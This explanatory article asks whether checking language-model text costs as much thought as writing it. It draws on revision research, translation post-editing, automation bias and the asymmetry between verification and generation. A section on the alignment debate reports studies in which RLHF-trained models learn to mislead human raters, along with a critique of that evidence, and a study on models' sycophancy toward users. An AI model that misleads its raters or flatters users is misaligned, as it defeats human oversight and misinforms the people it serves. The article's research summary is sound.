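# Checking and editing AI text: whether it takes as much thought as writing, and when it catches errors

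## What is the claim, and what does checking a text consist of?

A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that generates text on request. Anyone who asks one for a letter, a summary or a report gets a text they did not write and has to decide whether to use it. Checking means reading a finished text to judge whether it is true, complete and fit for its purpose. Editing means checking a text and changing it, which involves finding a fault, working out what is wrong, and repairing it. Producing, the alternative to both, means writing the text oneself, from planning to final wording. Checking and editing are older than language models. Translators have long corrected machine translations instead of translating from scratch (they call it post-editing), psychologists have studied how writers revise since about 1980, and researchers have studied for some fifty years how people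 supervise automated systems that are usually right.

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech who studies how people work with automated decision aids, argues that verifying new information is a different task from creating it, and not a simpler one. The Kansas Press Association reprinted her article from The Conversation as *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). A person writing a briefing can usually tell when it is done, but a person checking one has to choose what to check and how, without knowing whether it contains an error or where, and with no clear point at which to stop. Feigh compares the job to supervising a very fast and polished intern who delivers good and bad work in the same confident voice and is accountable for none of it. She also connects it to a problem that David Woods, another cognitive engineer, described in 1985, in which the automated system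 has practical authority over the work but the human is still responsible for it.

However, the research Feigh draws on for "not a simpler one" is mostly about memory and understanding. Researchers who pooled 86 studies found that people remember what they produced far better than what they only read, and Feigh reports the same pattern for understanding. That is a good reason to expect a checker to know a text less well than its writer would, but it does not show how hard checkers work, or how hard they would have to work to catch the errors. Feigh herself writes that the productivity studies she goes on to cite do not establish a universal verification "tax".

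### Three claims

Her argument touches on three claims that people often run together, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that people who check AI text in fact think as hard as people who write. To test it, researchers would give comparable people the same assignment, have some write the text and others check a machine's version, and measure mental effort in both groups, meaning the share of a person's limited attention and working memory that the task takes up. Roughly equal effort would support the claim, and clearly lower effort among the checkers would refute it. Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov (2026) argue in *Beyond Detection* that writing is how people learn to think clearly. If they are right, checkers would have to think hard to match writers.

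Surveys point against this claim. Scientists at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers who use AI tools at least once a week, and analyzed 936 examples of AI-assisted tasks. According to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), the workers did think critically, mainly to ensure the quality of their work, for instance by comparing output with outside sources. But the researchers also warned that the tools can inhibit critical engagement, and their paper's title mentions "self-reported reductions in cognitive effort". Lev Tankelevitch, a co-author, said in a statement for Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) that people may review AI output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes. In *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report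 from their global research that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. People who don't evaluate the output spend almost no effort checking it, so the claim cannot hold for everybody. It is harder to say how badly the claim fails, because these are people's own accounts and the 66% figure doesn't show how often they skipped the check.

A different claim is that a check good enough to catch most errors takes as much thought as writing the text. Surveys of this kind do not bear on that claim. If good checking were hard, we would expect people to skim AI text and miss the errors in it. A test has to measure both how hard each reviewer works and how many errors that reviewer catches. The claim gains support if the only reviewers who catch most errors are those who work about as hard as writers do. Reviewers who catch most errors with much less effort,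 perhaps because they know the subject or have a good checklist, would refute it.

Another claim is that checking is a separate skill from writing. Feigh describes a "skill swap", in which workers exchange some of the skills of creating for separate skills of supervising. This could be true even if checking were easy, because two skills can differ without one being more tiring. Evidence for it would be good writers who check badly, or practice at writing that doesn't improve checking. Evidence against it would be that the same people are always best at both and that training in either improves both. O'Brien (2022), in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, takes something like a middle position on translators. She writes that some translate very well and revise badly, and that others do the reverse, though she offers this as intuition, not a finding. She also reports the common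 suggestion that a good post-editor must first be a good translator, which is compatible with post-editing being a separate skill.

Feigh concludes that employers must give workers the time, training and authority to verify. It matters in practice which of the claims is true, because the case for more time depends on how much effort a reliable check takes, and the case for training depends on whether checking is a separate skill.

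### The steps of editing

The most detailed account of what an editor does comes from research on how people revise, which Becker surveys in *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes*. In 1980 Linda Flower and John Hayes proposed a model of writing as a set of mental processes, to replace the older model of a sequence of stages. By 1987 they and three colleagues had a model of revision, which drew on transcripts of people thinking aloud as they worked.

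In that model, the reviser starts with some idea of what the job is. Someone who thinks revising means fixing grammar will look for grammar faults. The reviser then reads to understand, which involves decoding the words, following the grammar, drawing inferences and getting the gist. Reading to evaluate also involves comparing that understanding with a standard, such as the facts, the purpose of the text or the needs of its audience. Detection is noticing that something is off, which may be no more than a feeling of unease. Diagnosis is recognizing it as a familiar kind of problem. The reviser then decides what to do, and may ignore the problem, put it off, search for more information, rewrite the passage, or revise only the faulty part. Revising the faulty part requires a diagnosis, but the reviser can throw the passage out and start again without one.

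Flower, Hayes and colleagues saw how much difference this makes in a 1986 experiment that Becker describes. They asked students, teachers and professional writers to turn a coach's letter to a colleague about college sports into a handout for first-year students. The experimenters had planted errors in the letter so that they knew how many there were to find. The expert writers detected only 58% of these errors but removed 91%. The researchers gave two reasons. Experts who find a large problem deal with it and stop looking for others, and they find it quicker to rewrite everything where problems are dense. The students had more trouble detecting the planted errors and added many new problems as they rewrote.

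So a text can come out nearly clean even though the reviser noticed little more than half of its problems. But the experts achieved this partly by writing new text, and Becker notes that rewriting can overload working memory when the task is complex. Rewriting also doesn't help much with errors of fact, because someone who rewrites a sentence around a false number will carry the number over.

People who revise their own work also have an advantage. In a simpler model that Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia published in 1983, revision begins when writers compare the words on the page with the text they had in mind. A person who checks a language model's text can compare it only with their request and what they know about the subject. Post-editors, the translators who correct machine translations, also have the source text. O'Brien writes that they have to understand both the source sentence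 and the machine's translation, identify the errors, work out how to fix them, and make the changes.

### A summary with four errors

Suppose a manager asks a language model for a 300-word summary of a 40-page report on a school tutoring programme. The summary reads well but has four errors.

| Error | In the summary | What is actually the case |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "pupls" | "pupils" |
| Wrong figure | Reading scores rose by 14 per cent | The report's results table has 4 per cent |
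| Invented citation | Two economists found the same in a 2019 paper | No such paper exists |
| Missing caveat | Nothing | The schools volunteered, and the researchers warn against expecting the same result elsewhere |

The manager needs only the page and a knowledge of English spelling to find the typo, and detects, diagnoses and repairs it almost at once.

The sentence with the wrong figure is in good English and reports a believable result. If the summary also contained the scores before and after, the manager might catch the error by doing the arithmetic, but here nothing on the page conflicts with the figure. Unless they already know the result, the manager has to open the report, find the right table, check that it covers the same pupils and year, and compare the figures.

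For the invented citation, even the report is not enough. The paper's absence from the reference list is suspicious, but a language model can add material from elsewhere, some of it real. To settle the matter the manager has to search a library catalogue or database, and has to know how to tell a paper that does not exist from one that is merely hard to find. (Had the paper existed, they would still have needed to open it to see whether it supports the sentence.)

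Because no sentence in the summary corresponds to the missing caveat, the manager could correct the figure, delete the citation, confirm every other statement against the report, and still miss it. To catch it, the manager has to read the report, or at least its sections on method and limitations, and judge which of its points the summary's readers need. Somebody who knows this kind of research might think to ask how the schools came to take part, but would still have to find the answer in the report. O'Brien reproduces translation industry guidelines for "light" post-editing, a quick edit that aims only at essential fixes. Even under these guidelines, the editor is supposed to make sure that no information has been left out or added.

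A manager who reads only the summary is much like an editor who cannot read the original language. Companies had hoped to save money by having such editors correct machine translations. Krings challenged that idea in *Repairing Texts* and had translators post-edit both with and without the source text.

### Measuring effort and errors

Krings also argued for measuring the effort of post-editing in three ways: time, keystrokes and mental effort. Time is easy to measure, and companies mostly measure only that. Keystrokes, which Krings called technical effort, cover typing, deleting and moving text. Researchers log them or calculate an edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions that turns one text into another. In the tutoring summary, the manager repairs "pupls" by inserting one letter and the wrong figure by deleting one digit. Both repairs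 have a distance of 1, although the manager had to go through a 40-page report before making the second one.

Mental effort is harder to measure. Nunes Vieira (2017) points out in *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation* that nobody can measure it directly, so researchers rely on signs of it. Nunes Vieira had 19 people post-edit machine translations of French news articles while an eye tracker recorded how often and how long their eyes rested on the text. They rated their effort from 1 to 9 after each sentence. Because talking can interfere with the work, a separate group of nine people thought aloud while editing the same articles.

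The measures can disagree. O'Brien notes that translators may produce text faster with machine output yet feel more tired. The keystroke count is nearly useless for pure checking, since a reader can study a page for ten minutes and rightly leave it alone without typing anything.

Effort is only half of what an experimenter needs to know. The other half is the catch rate, the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds:

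catch rate = errors found ÷ errors present

A manager who proofreads the summary without opening the report finds only the least important of its four errors, a catch rate of 25%. A reviewer can also get a high catch rate without checking carefully, because someone who queried every sentence would catch the typo, the figure and the citation without reading any of them. Experimenters therefore also count false alarms, which are correct passages that the reviewer marks as wrong. Microsoft (2024) covers both measures with the term "appropriate reliance", which means that users accept correct AI outputs and reject incorrect ones. A single accuracy score can hide a change in the catch rate. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study in which the catch rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when people had an AI assistant, while their overall accuracy hardly changed.

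### Over-reliance and its causes

Passi and Vorvoreanu, in *Overreliance on AI*, define over-reliance roughly as accepting AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, also include handing a task to a system when one should not, and they stress that over-reliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. It therefore differs from trust, since a person may doubt a system and still rely on it to save time.

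Two causes of over-reliance are automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than one should because it usually works, as when the manager skims the tutoring summary because the last twenty were fine. Automation bias means letting a machine's advice replace one's own search for evidence and judgement of it, as when the manager looks for the 2019 paper, fails to find it, and decides that the model must be right. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that the two overlap and that attention plays a central role in both. Over-reliance can also happen without either. A manager who reads the results table carefully but misunderstands it may accept the 14 per cent in good faith. Complacency does not lead to over-reliance if the summary happens to contain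 no errors, since the reader then accepts nothing wrong.

Automation researchers further divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. Repeating the 14 per cent at a meeting is an error of commission. Someone who extends the programme to every school in the district without considering how the first schools came to take part has made an error of omission.

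Real cases seldom show why someone missed an error. Lockey and Gillespie mention that the consulting firm Deloitte Australia had to apologize for multiple AI-generated errors in a report for the Australian government that cost A$440,000. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. The lawyers over-relied on the model, but nobody can tell from the brief alone whether they skimmed it, trusted the model over their own research or ran out of time.

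## Is checking easier than producing in principle?

Checking is easier than producing for many problems. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates against the rules, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by reading each row, column and box once. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives this example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* and adds that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, while checking that it works is quick. The difference is even larger for factoring. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), John D. Cook imagines multiplying two 1000-digit primes and giving someone only the product. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them.

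The formal class for such problems is NP. It contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. ("Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) If the question is whether a Sudoku has a solution, the certificate is a filled-in grid. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case some problems are harder to solve than to check, but nobody has proved it. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, concerns how slow the search for a solution has to be. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog *Computational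 Complexity*.

Any method of checking answers can also be used to produce them, slowly, by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) therefore attributes the whole gap between producing and checking to the effort of searching, which someone checking a finished answer doesn't have to do.

However, NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. Computer programs are a counterexample. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. The comparison is a little unfair, because the writer can choose an easy program while the checker has to handle any program. But a person checking a language model's draft also has to work with text they didn't choose. *The Generation-Recognition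 Asymmetry* (2026) makes a similar distinction for formal grammars, where the input determines how hard the recognizer's task is, while the generator has some choice. Similarly, a manager writing a summary can keep to the parts of the subject they understand, but when checking one they also have to work through the parts they don't, or cut them.

### Why prose is harder to check than a Sudoku

Prose normally comes without a certificate. In the tutoring summary, the false sentence about a 14 per cent rise looks the same as it would if it were true. The manager can ask the model for a page reference, which can help them go straight to the right table. But a reference is a weaker certificate than a filled-in grid, because it may be wrong or invented.

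People can often recognize a right answer that they could not have come up with, just as they can pick a name from a list when they can't remember it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this gap from the computational gap between solving a problem and checking a solution. The distinction matters for AI text because recognition only helps readers who have come across the fact before.

Omissions are harder to catch, because the checker has to recall what should be there. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that language models are better at judging a given answer than at listing all the acceptable ones, and compares this with the gap between recognition and recall in people. The experiments were on models, but the same reasoning applies to human checkers. To notice the missing caveat in the tutoring summary, the manager has to work out what a good summary would contain, which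 is much of the work of writing one.

The rules of Sudoku are also fixed and public, while people may not decide what a text needs until they see a draft. A school board and the programme's accountants need different things from a summary, but the manager may have asked only for "a summary". *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes checks outside exact domains as approximate judgements of quality. Using such a check to choose among drafts improves the expected result but does not guarantee a correct one.

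### Knowing when to stop

A Sudoku check ends when the reader has gone through every row, column and box, but a text check has no such end, because finding three errors doesn't tell the reader whether there was a fourth. Statisticians have studied this problem for misprints. Ferguson and Hardwick's *Stopping rules for proofreading* (1989) assigns a penalty to each reading and to each misprint that remains when the reader stops. The reader must choose the number of readings that keeps the expected total penalty lowest.

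To solve it, the reader needs an estimate of how many errors remain, which is easy to get wrong. An earlier model assumed that a reader is equally likely to catch any misprint. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, objected that "adn" is much easier to spot than a wrong cross-reference to an equation. Readers tend to catch the easy errors first, so those left are mostly hard, and the next reading finds fewer of them than the average catch rate suggests. In one of Tierney's examples, readers catch 90% of errors on average, and after four readings the earlier model underestimates the remaining errors by a factor of 22.

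That factor applies to a very small number, since a text that started with 100 errors would have about 0.2 left instead of 0.01. The mistake becomes serious when some errors are very hard to spot. Suppose a long report has ten typos, which each reading catches with 90% probability, and ten wrong figures, which each reading catches with 10% probability. After three readings, about 7.3 errors would remain, nearly all of them wrong figures, but someone who relied on the average probability of 50% would expect only 2.5. Tierney suggests sorting errors into types and keeping a separate count for each.

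A second reader offers another way to estimate what is left. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, explains a method that the mathematician George Pólya published in 1976. If one reader finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, the estimated number that both missed is

missed by both = (a − c)(b − c) ÷ c

If two readers find 30 and 24 errors, with 20 in common, the estimated number of errors both missed is 10 × 4 ÷ 20 = 2. The method assumes that the first reader is as likely to find the errors the second reader caught as any others. If both readers look only at the page, they will find mostly the same typos and miss the wrong figures, and the formula will return a number near zero.

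### From quotations to strategic advice

All this makes some kinds of text much cheaper to check than others.

| Output | The obvious check | What that check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Find the passage and compare the words | Whether the context changes the meaning |
| Calculation | Redo it, or put the answer back into the problem | Whether the inputs and the method were right |
| Code with tests | Run the tests | Cases the tests don't cover, and security holes |
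| Literature summary | Open each cited paper | Papers that the summary should have included |
| Strategic advice | Follow the reasoning and question the assumptions | Whether the advice works, and whether other advice would have worked better |

The first two are close to the Sudoku, provided the checker has the original or the inputs. Tests make code easy to check because somebody has already written down part of what the code must do. Checking the papers a literature summary cites is slow but finite, whereas looking for missing papers means repeating some of the original search. For strategic advice, there may be no answer to check against when the manager has to act.

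Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around these differences. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, which they write as

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time until we learn how the result turned out. It is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for a venture capital investment. The delay matters even if the expert reads for only ten minutes, because someone is responsible for the result until the outcome is known. Experience reduces the cost of checking, since an expert can often foresee the outcome. But experienced people are expensive, and if wages rise faster than experience, a check by a better expert costs more even though it takes less time.

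A task is unverifiable in practice if verifying it costs more than the user is willing to pay. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect this zone to grow because more computing power makes machine output cheaper but not human checking time. Strategic advice would usually fall there. They contrast this with "easy verification", where people can confirm a protein structure or a mathematical proof without working out how the machine found it. They are also wary of using AI to check AI, which makes verification look cheaper but lets errors through if both systems have the same blind spots.

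The formula is theoretical, and nobody has fitted it to measured costs. Catalini and colleagues are also optimistic about everyday checks. They attribute the early success of chatbots partly to people's ability to verify the output in seconds. A reader can see in seconds that an answer is on topic and clearly written, but finding out whether its figures are right takes longer.

### The dispute in AI alignment

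AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and some of its plans depend on checking being easier than producing. Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People rate outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those rated highly. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Some researchers also hope to have AI systems do alignment research while people check the results.

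Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended that hope in December 2022 in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike's first premise is that evaluation is easier than generation in many unrelated domains. The examples start with NP and then sport, where most spectators can tell who is winning although few could play at that level. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies judge employees in far less time than the employees spend on their jobs; otherwise they would promote and fire people more or less at random.

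Leike's most detailed example is academic review. Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. The second premise is that alignment research resembles these domains. Leike grants that the examples do not prove this, but argues that if it were false, even a human who solved alignment could never convince anyone else. If both premises hold, people should spend their time evaluating AI systems' research, with AI help, and let those systems do most of the generating.

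The NeurIPS figures are weaker evidence than they look. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on about 62% of them, and two careful committees can agree on a paper while missing the same mistake. Leike says only that the claim seems true for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and a paper can get in without being right.

Leike also lists exceptions. A signature is easier to write than to authenticate, and buyers of nutritional supplements can't judge them without laboratory equipment. Something built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than something honest. And if reviewers aren't allowed to run code because it could be dangerous, Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. Most readers of AI text face a mild version of this problem, since they can't run a summary to see whether it works.

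In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (June 2022), Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training on human feedback, made the broader claim that practical experience in research and development shows verification to be "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, who had argued that people could not verify important contributions from AI systems, for instance to alignment research. Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He gave little further argument, and said that he was stating most of his disagreements without arguing for them. His premise is also about fields where people can build something and test it.

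John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejected this in June 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that if he picked a random thing in his house and researched it thoroughly, it would usually turn out to be bad in some way that he would have paid to have fixed, but hadn't noticed because he didn't know what to pay attention to. Since such faults don't affect what people buy, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. Wentworth argues that people who delegate alignment research are in the same position. They don't understand well enough what they want, so the research they get back will tend to be bad in important ways that they don't see.

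Wentworth's argument depends mostly on the premise about household goods, which he supports mainly with one earlier argument about portable air conditioners. One reader commented on the essay that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed good ideas in them. Other examples in the discussion are closer to text. A reader of a single medical paper can look for signs of made-up data or statistical tricks, but often can't tell from the paper whether its result is correct. Someone who gets a large piece of code from a contractor could in principle verify it formally, but writing down exactly what the code should do may be as much work as writing the code.

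Wentworth argues that checking is hard, while Leike and Christiano argue that it is easier than producing, so part of their disagreement is about different claims. Both can be true of a refrigerator, because a buyer who overlooks its faults would still find it far harder to build a better one. In Leike's best examples, the producers are experts and the evaluators are not, which makes the difference in difficulty look large. The difference is smaller when the same person could do either job, as when a manager asks for a 300-word summary that they could usually write in an hour or two. It may even disappear if the text is full of unfamiliar facts.

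Leike has since put more emphasis on giving people help with checking. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he points out that people are not very good at finding bugs in code, but that if a model points to a possible bug, it is much easier to judge whether the bug is real. The model does the searching and the person only has to check the result, as with a Sudoku solution. This doesn't help the reader if the model misses the error too.

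If raters miss certain errors, training on their ratings could favor those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human approval can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more correct. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later weakened this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that in the question-answering experiments, the model usually saw too little of a story to answer questions about it, and the automatic judge scoring its answers did not see the story. When they fixed this in one setting and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

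The related habit of flattering and agreeing with users may not come mainly from human approval either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured this habit in three open models at each stage of training. Before any training on human preferences, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether checking is easier than writing is a different question from whether it pays, and a small calculation shows how the two come apart. Suppose a person can either write a text or use a model's draft. Writing takes *W* minutes. There is a chance *q* that the person's own text has a serious error, which would cost *L* minutes to put right later. The expected cost of writing is

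W + q·L

For the draft, *p* is the chance of a serious error, *C* the time spent checking, *d* the catch rate and *F* the time it takes to repair an error the check has found. The expected cost is

C + p·d·F + p·(1 − d)·L

The middle term covers errors the person catches and repairs, and the last term covers errors that get through. The results below use invented values: an hour to write (*W* = 60), a 2% chance of a serious error in one's own text (*q* = 0.02), ten hours lost if an error gets through (*L* = 600), and 20 minutes to repair one (*F* = 20). The quick check takes 15 minutes and catches 40% of errors, and the thorough check takes 30 minutes and catches 80%.

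| Option | Cost if 20% of drafts have a serious error | Cost if 2% do |
|---|---|---|
| Write it oneself | 72 | 72 |
| Use the draft unchecked | 120 | 12 |
| 15-minute check | 88.6 | 22.4 |
| 30-minute check | 57.2 | 32.7 |

When one draft in five has a serious error, the quick check takes a quarter of the time that writing does, but it loses more time later than it saves. It misses 60% of the errors, and these add 72 minutes on average, as much time as writing the text. Doubling the checking time reduces the time added by missed errors to 24 minutes on average, which brings the total down to 57.2 minutes, less than writing takes.

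When only one draft in fifty has a serious error, the cheapest course is not to check at all. The 15-minute check prevents less than five minutes of expected loss. In general a check beats no check only if

C < p·d·(L − F)

With these values, both checks start to save time on average when about 6.5% of drafts have a serious error. The threshold is the same for both because the second check takes twice as long and catches twice as many errors, though real checks may not follow this pattern. The time lost to a missed error matters as much as the error rate. If a missed error took up 100 hours instead of ten, then even at a 2% error rate the unchecked draft would take up 120 minutes on average and the thoroughly checked one about 54.

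To bring the drafts with a 20% error rate down to the 2% rate of the person's own texts, a check has to catch 90% of the errors. By the same formulas, such a check is worth doing if it takes less than about 56 minutes, which is nearly as long as writing. So the fact that people find drafts worth using doesn't show that good checking is quick. How long checks take and how many errors they catch have to be measured.

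The model measures minutes rather than mental effort, and it leaves out the time lost to false alarms and whatever the person would have learned by writing. It also requires a known error rate, which people rarely have. A manager who believes that 2% of drafts have a serious error will sensibly skip the check and expect to lose an average of 12 minutes per draft. If the true rate is 20%, the average loss is 120 minutes.

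## How much mental effort does checking take?

The time a check takes does not show how hard the checker is thinking. The most direct evidence on mental effort comes from experiments in which people reviewed their own texts as they wrote. At any given moment, reviewing took about as much effort as writing. But people who edit machine text often report that it is less demanding than writing. Both findings can be right, since people can check a text closely or barely at all.

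### How researchers measure mental effort

Each of the main ways to estimate mental effort has its own difficulty.

| Method | What researchers record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Second task | How much more slowly people respond to a beep while they work | A response may be slow because the beep came at a bad moment |
| Pauses | Gaps between keystrokes, often of a second or more | A pause may mean planning, evaluating or daydreaming |
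| Eye movements | How long the eyes rest on a word, how far they jump, how wide the pupils are | Pupils also widen with interest, and people who skim look briefly at hard words too |
| NASA-TLX | People's own ratings of how demanding a task was | People misjudge their own effort |
| EEG | Electrical activity at the scalp | No pattern corresponds to a fixed amount of effort |

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. It is cheap, and unlike the other methods it measures how the work feels. But Levy and Ransdell reported in *Is writing as difficult as it seems* (1995) that writers overestimated the effort they put into planning and generating text, and that ten weeks of practice did not improve their estimates. If such overestimates are common, questionnaires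 will exaggerate how much effort people save by checking a text instead of writing it.

The second-task method doesn't depend on such estimates. It assumes that attention is limited, so that the more of it a person's main task takes up, the more slowly they respond to anything else. Piolat, Kellogg and Farioli (2001), in *The Triple Task Technique for Studying Writing Processes*, describe the usual procedure. Students first click a mouse as fast as they can whenever they hear a beep, with nothing else to do. They then write an essay while beeps come at unpredictable moments, about every 30 seconds, and click again each time. The measure of effort is the difference:

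interference = response time while writing − response time with nothing else to do

If a student normally takes 550 milliseconds to click after a beep but takes 1,070 while rereading a paragraph, the interference is 520 milliseconds. After each click, the student presses a key to report what they were doing when the beep came, such as planning or evaluating. The method is useful here because these reports allow interference to be measured separately for each activity.

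The beeps don't seem to disturb the writing much. In earlier tests that Piolat and colleagues review, students who had to respond to beeps wrote texts of about the same length and fluency as students who did not. Writers also seem mostly able to tell planning from reviewing. When Kellogg had writers think aloud and then sort their own recorded remarks into the categories, 82% of their choices matched the experimenter's.

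Pashler (1994) raised a more basic objection. Experiments with pairs of simple tasks suggest that people can choose only one action at a time, and probably can't retrieve something from memory while choosing. In that case, a writer who is choosing a word when the beep sounds has to finish before responding. A slow response then shows that the writer was busy with a step that can't be done for two tasks at once, but not necessarily that writing took up much of a general supply of attention. This makes it harder to say what the response times measure, but they still show how fully an activity occupies a person.

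### Reviewing compared with writing

Ronald Kellogg, a psychologist who developed the method, used it in an experiment with 42 college students. Each wrote a newspaper-style account of half an inning of baseball and an editorial calling for a cap on players' salaries. Kellogg also grouped the students by their scores on a baseball quiz. The table shows the average interference in milliseconds.

| Activity when the beep came | Knew little about baseball | Knew a lot about baseball |
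|---|---|---|
| Planning ideas | 351 | 233 |
| Putting ideas into words | 315 | 225 |
| Reviewing ideas or text | 350 | 224 |

Reviewing was about as demanding as planning and putting ideas into words, and the small differences between the three were not statistically reliable. The only reliable difference was that students who knew a lot about baseball, the subject, had about a third less interference, the measure of effort, than students who knew little. Knowledgeable students had less interference when reviewing than the other students had when writing sentences. So how hard a person works may depend more on what they know about the subject than on whether they are checking or writing.

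Piolat and colleagues found much the same with 29 students who wrote about rising tuition fees. They separated evaluating (judging whether an idea or passage was good enough) from revising (changing it). The interference was 518 milliseconds for evaluating, 565 for revising, 534 for planning and 485 for putting ideas into words. Again, the differences were not reliable. Both experiments had too few students to detect a small difference, so the results suggest that the activities are similarly demanding but don't prove that they are equally so.

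This may be because all these activities draw on the same limited working memory. In *Competition for Working Memory among Writing Processes*, Kellogg (2001) had students write in longhand or on a word processor. Longhand was presumably more practiced at the time, and when it freed some capacity, reviewing benefited more than planning did. An editor who struggles with unfamiliar software may therefore have less attention left for the text.

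These experiments are only partial evidence on whether checking AI text takes as much thought as writing, because neither included people who reviewed someone else's text. The students had the advantage of reviewing their own words, but they also had to keep in mind what they would write next, which someone reading a finished text does not. Kellogg also notes that writing is demanding compared with reading and learning, so someone who reads a text without questioning it probably works less hard than a writer.

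Interference also measures effort at a given moment, not over a whole job. If checking and writing are equally demanding at each moment, but writing a text takes an hour and checking one takes 15 minutes, the checker does about a quarter of the mental work. Checking would be as much work as writing only if it took as long or was more intense.

### Editing machine text

In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma, 2021), ten professional translators worked through 200 sentences from English news articles. Each translated half of the sentences from scratch and corrected machine translations of the other half. They paused for more than a second between keystrokes about 31 times per sentence when translating from scratch and 12 times when correcting, a fall of 63%.

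The drop in the number of pauses is weak evidence that post-editing takes much less mental effort, though Ahsan and colleagues interpret it that way. Post-editors used 59% fewer keystrokes, which gave them fewer chances to pause between keystrokes. The number of pauses would have fallen by about as much even if the translators had thought just as hard about each change. Pauses averaged 6.77 seconds when translating and 7.71 seconds when post-editing, a difference that was not statistically significant. Translators also waited about as long before their first keystroke in both conditions, 35 seconds when translating and 37 when post-editing. Post-editors have to read both the source sentence and the machine translation before starting, which may offset the time they save on thinking of a translation.

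Doctors who answered patients' questions did rate editing as less demanding than writing. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each doctor answered 48 questions: 16 from scratch, 16 by editing a draft from a language model, and 16 by telling the model how to change its draft. Each question got one answer by each method, which gave 432 answers. Afterwards the doctors filled in a version of the NASA-TLX with five-point scales. They rated writing from scratch as the most demanding, both mentally and physically, followed by editing and then instructing the model.

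The doctors also described a change in what they had to think about. When they wrote, they had to recall everything that mattered, and one kept wondering, "Am I forgetting something?" When they edited, the draft supplied most of the points, but they had to search it for problems and decide what to cut and where to put anything they added. One called the drafts a "maze of information". Those who instructed the model had to phrase the request and then check that the model had followed it. In five cases it had not. For instance, one doctor asked it to remove the third sentence and it removed the second.

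The times only partly match the ratings. Doctors took 52 seconds on average to write an answer and 28 to edit a draft, but the second figure includes the 110 of 144 drafts that they left unchanged. When they did change a draft, they took about 50 seconds, as long as writing an answer. Changing a draft by giving instructions took 85 seconds, yet the doctors rated this method the least demanding. Only nine doctors gave ratings, and they knew which method they were rating. Part of the drop in perceived effort may have come from having less to type.

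Having AI text doesn't always make the work feel easier. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to read a short story by O. Henry and then do an analytical and a creative writing task, in some cases with an AI suggestion beside the editor. For the analytical task, the suggestion was a complete answer. People who had it rated their total workload at 3.4, against 3.6 for those without it, a difference small enough to be chance. For the creative task, the suggestion was an outline, and ratings for effort were higher with it (5.7) than without it (4.9). This was the only statistically significant result among 14 comparisons, so it could easily be chance too. Participants were writing their own texts, so those with a suggestion had to read it and decide what to use in addition to writing.

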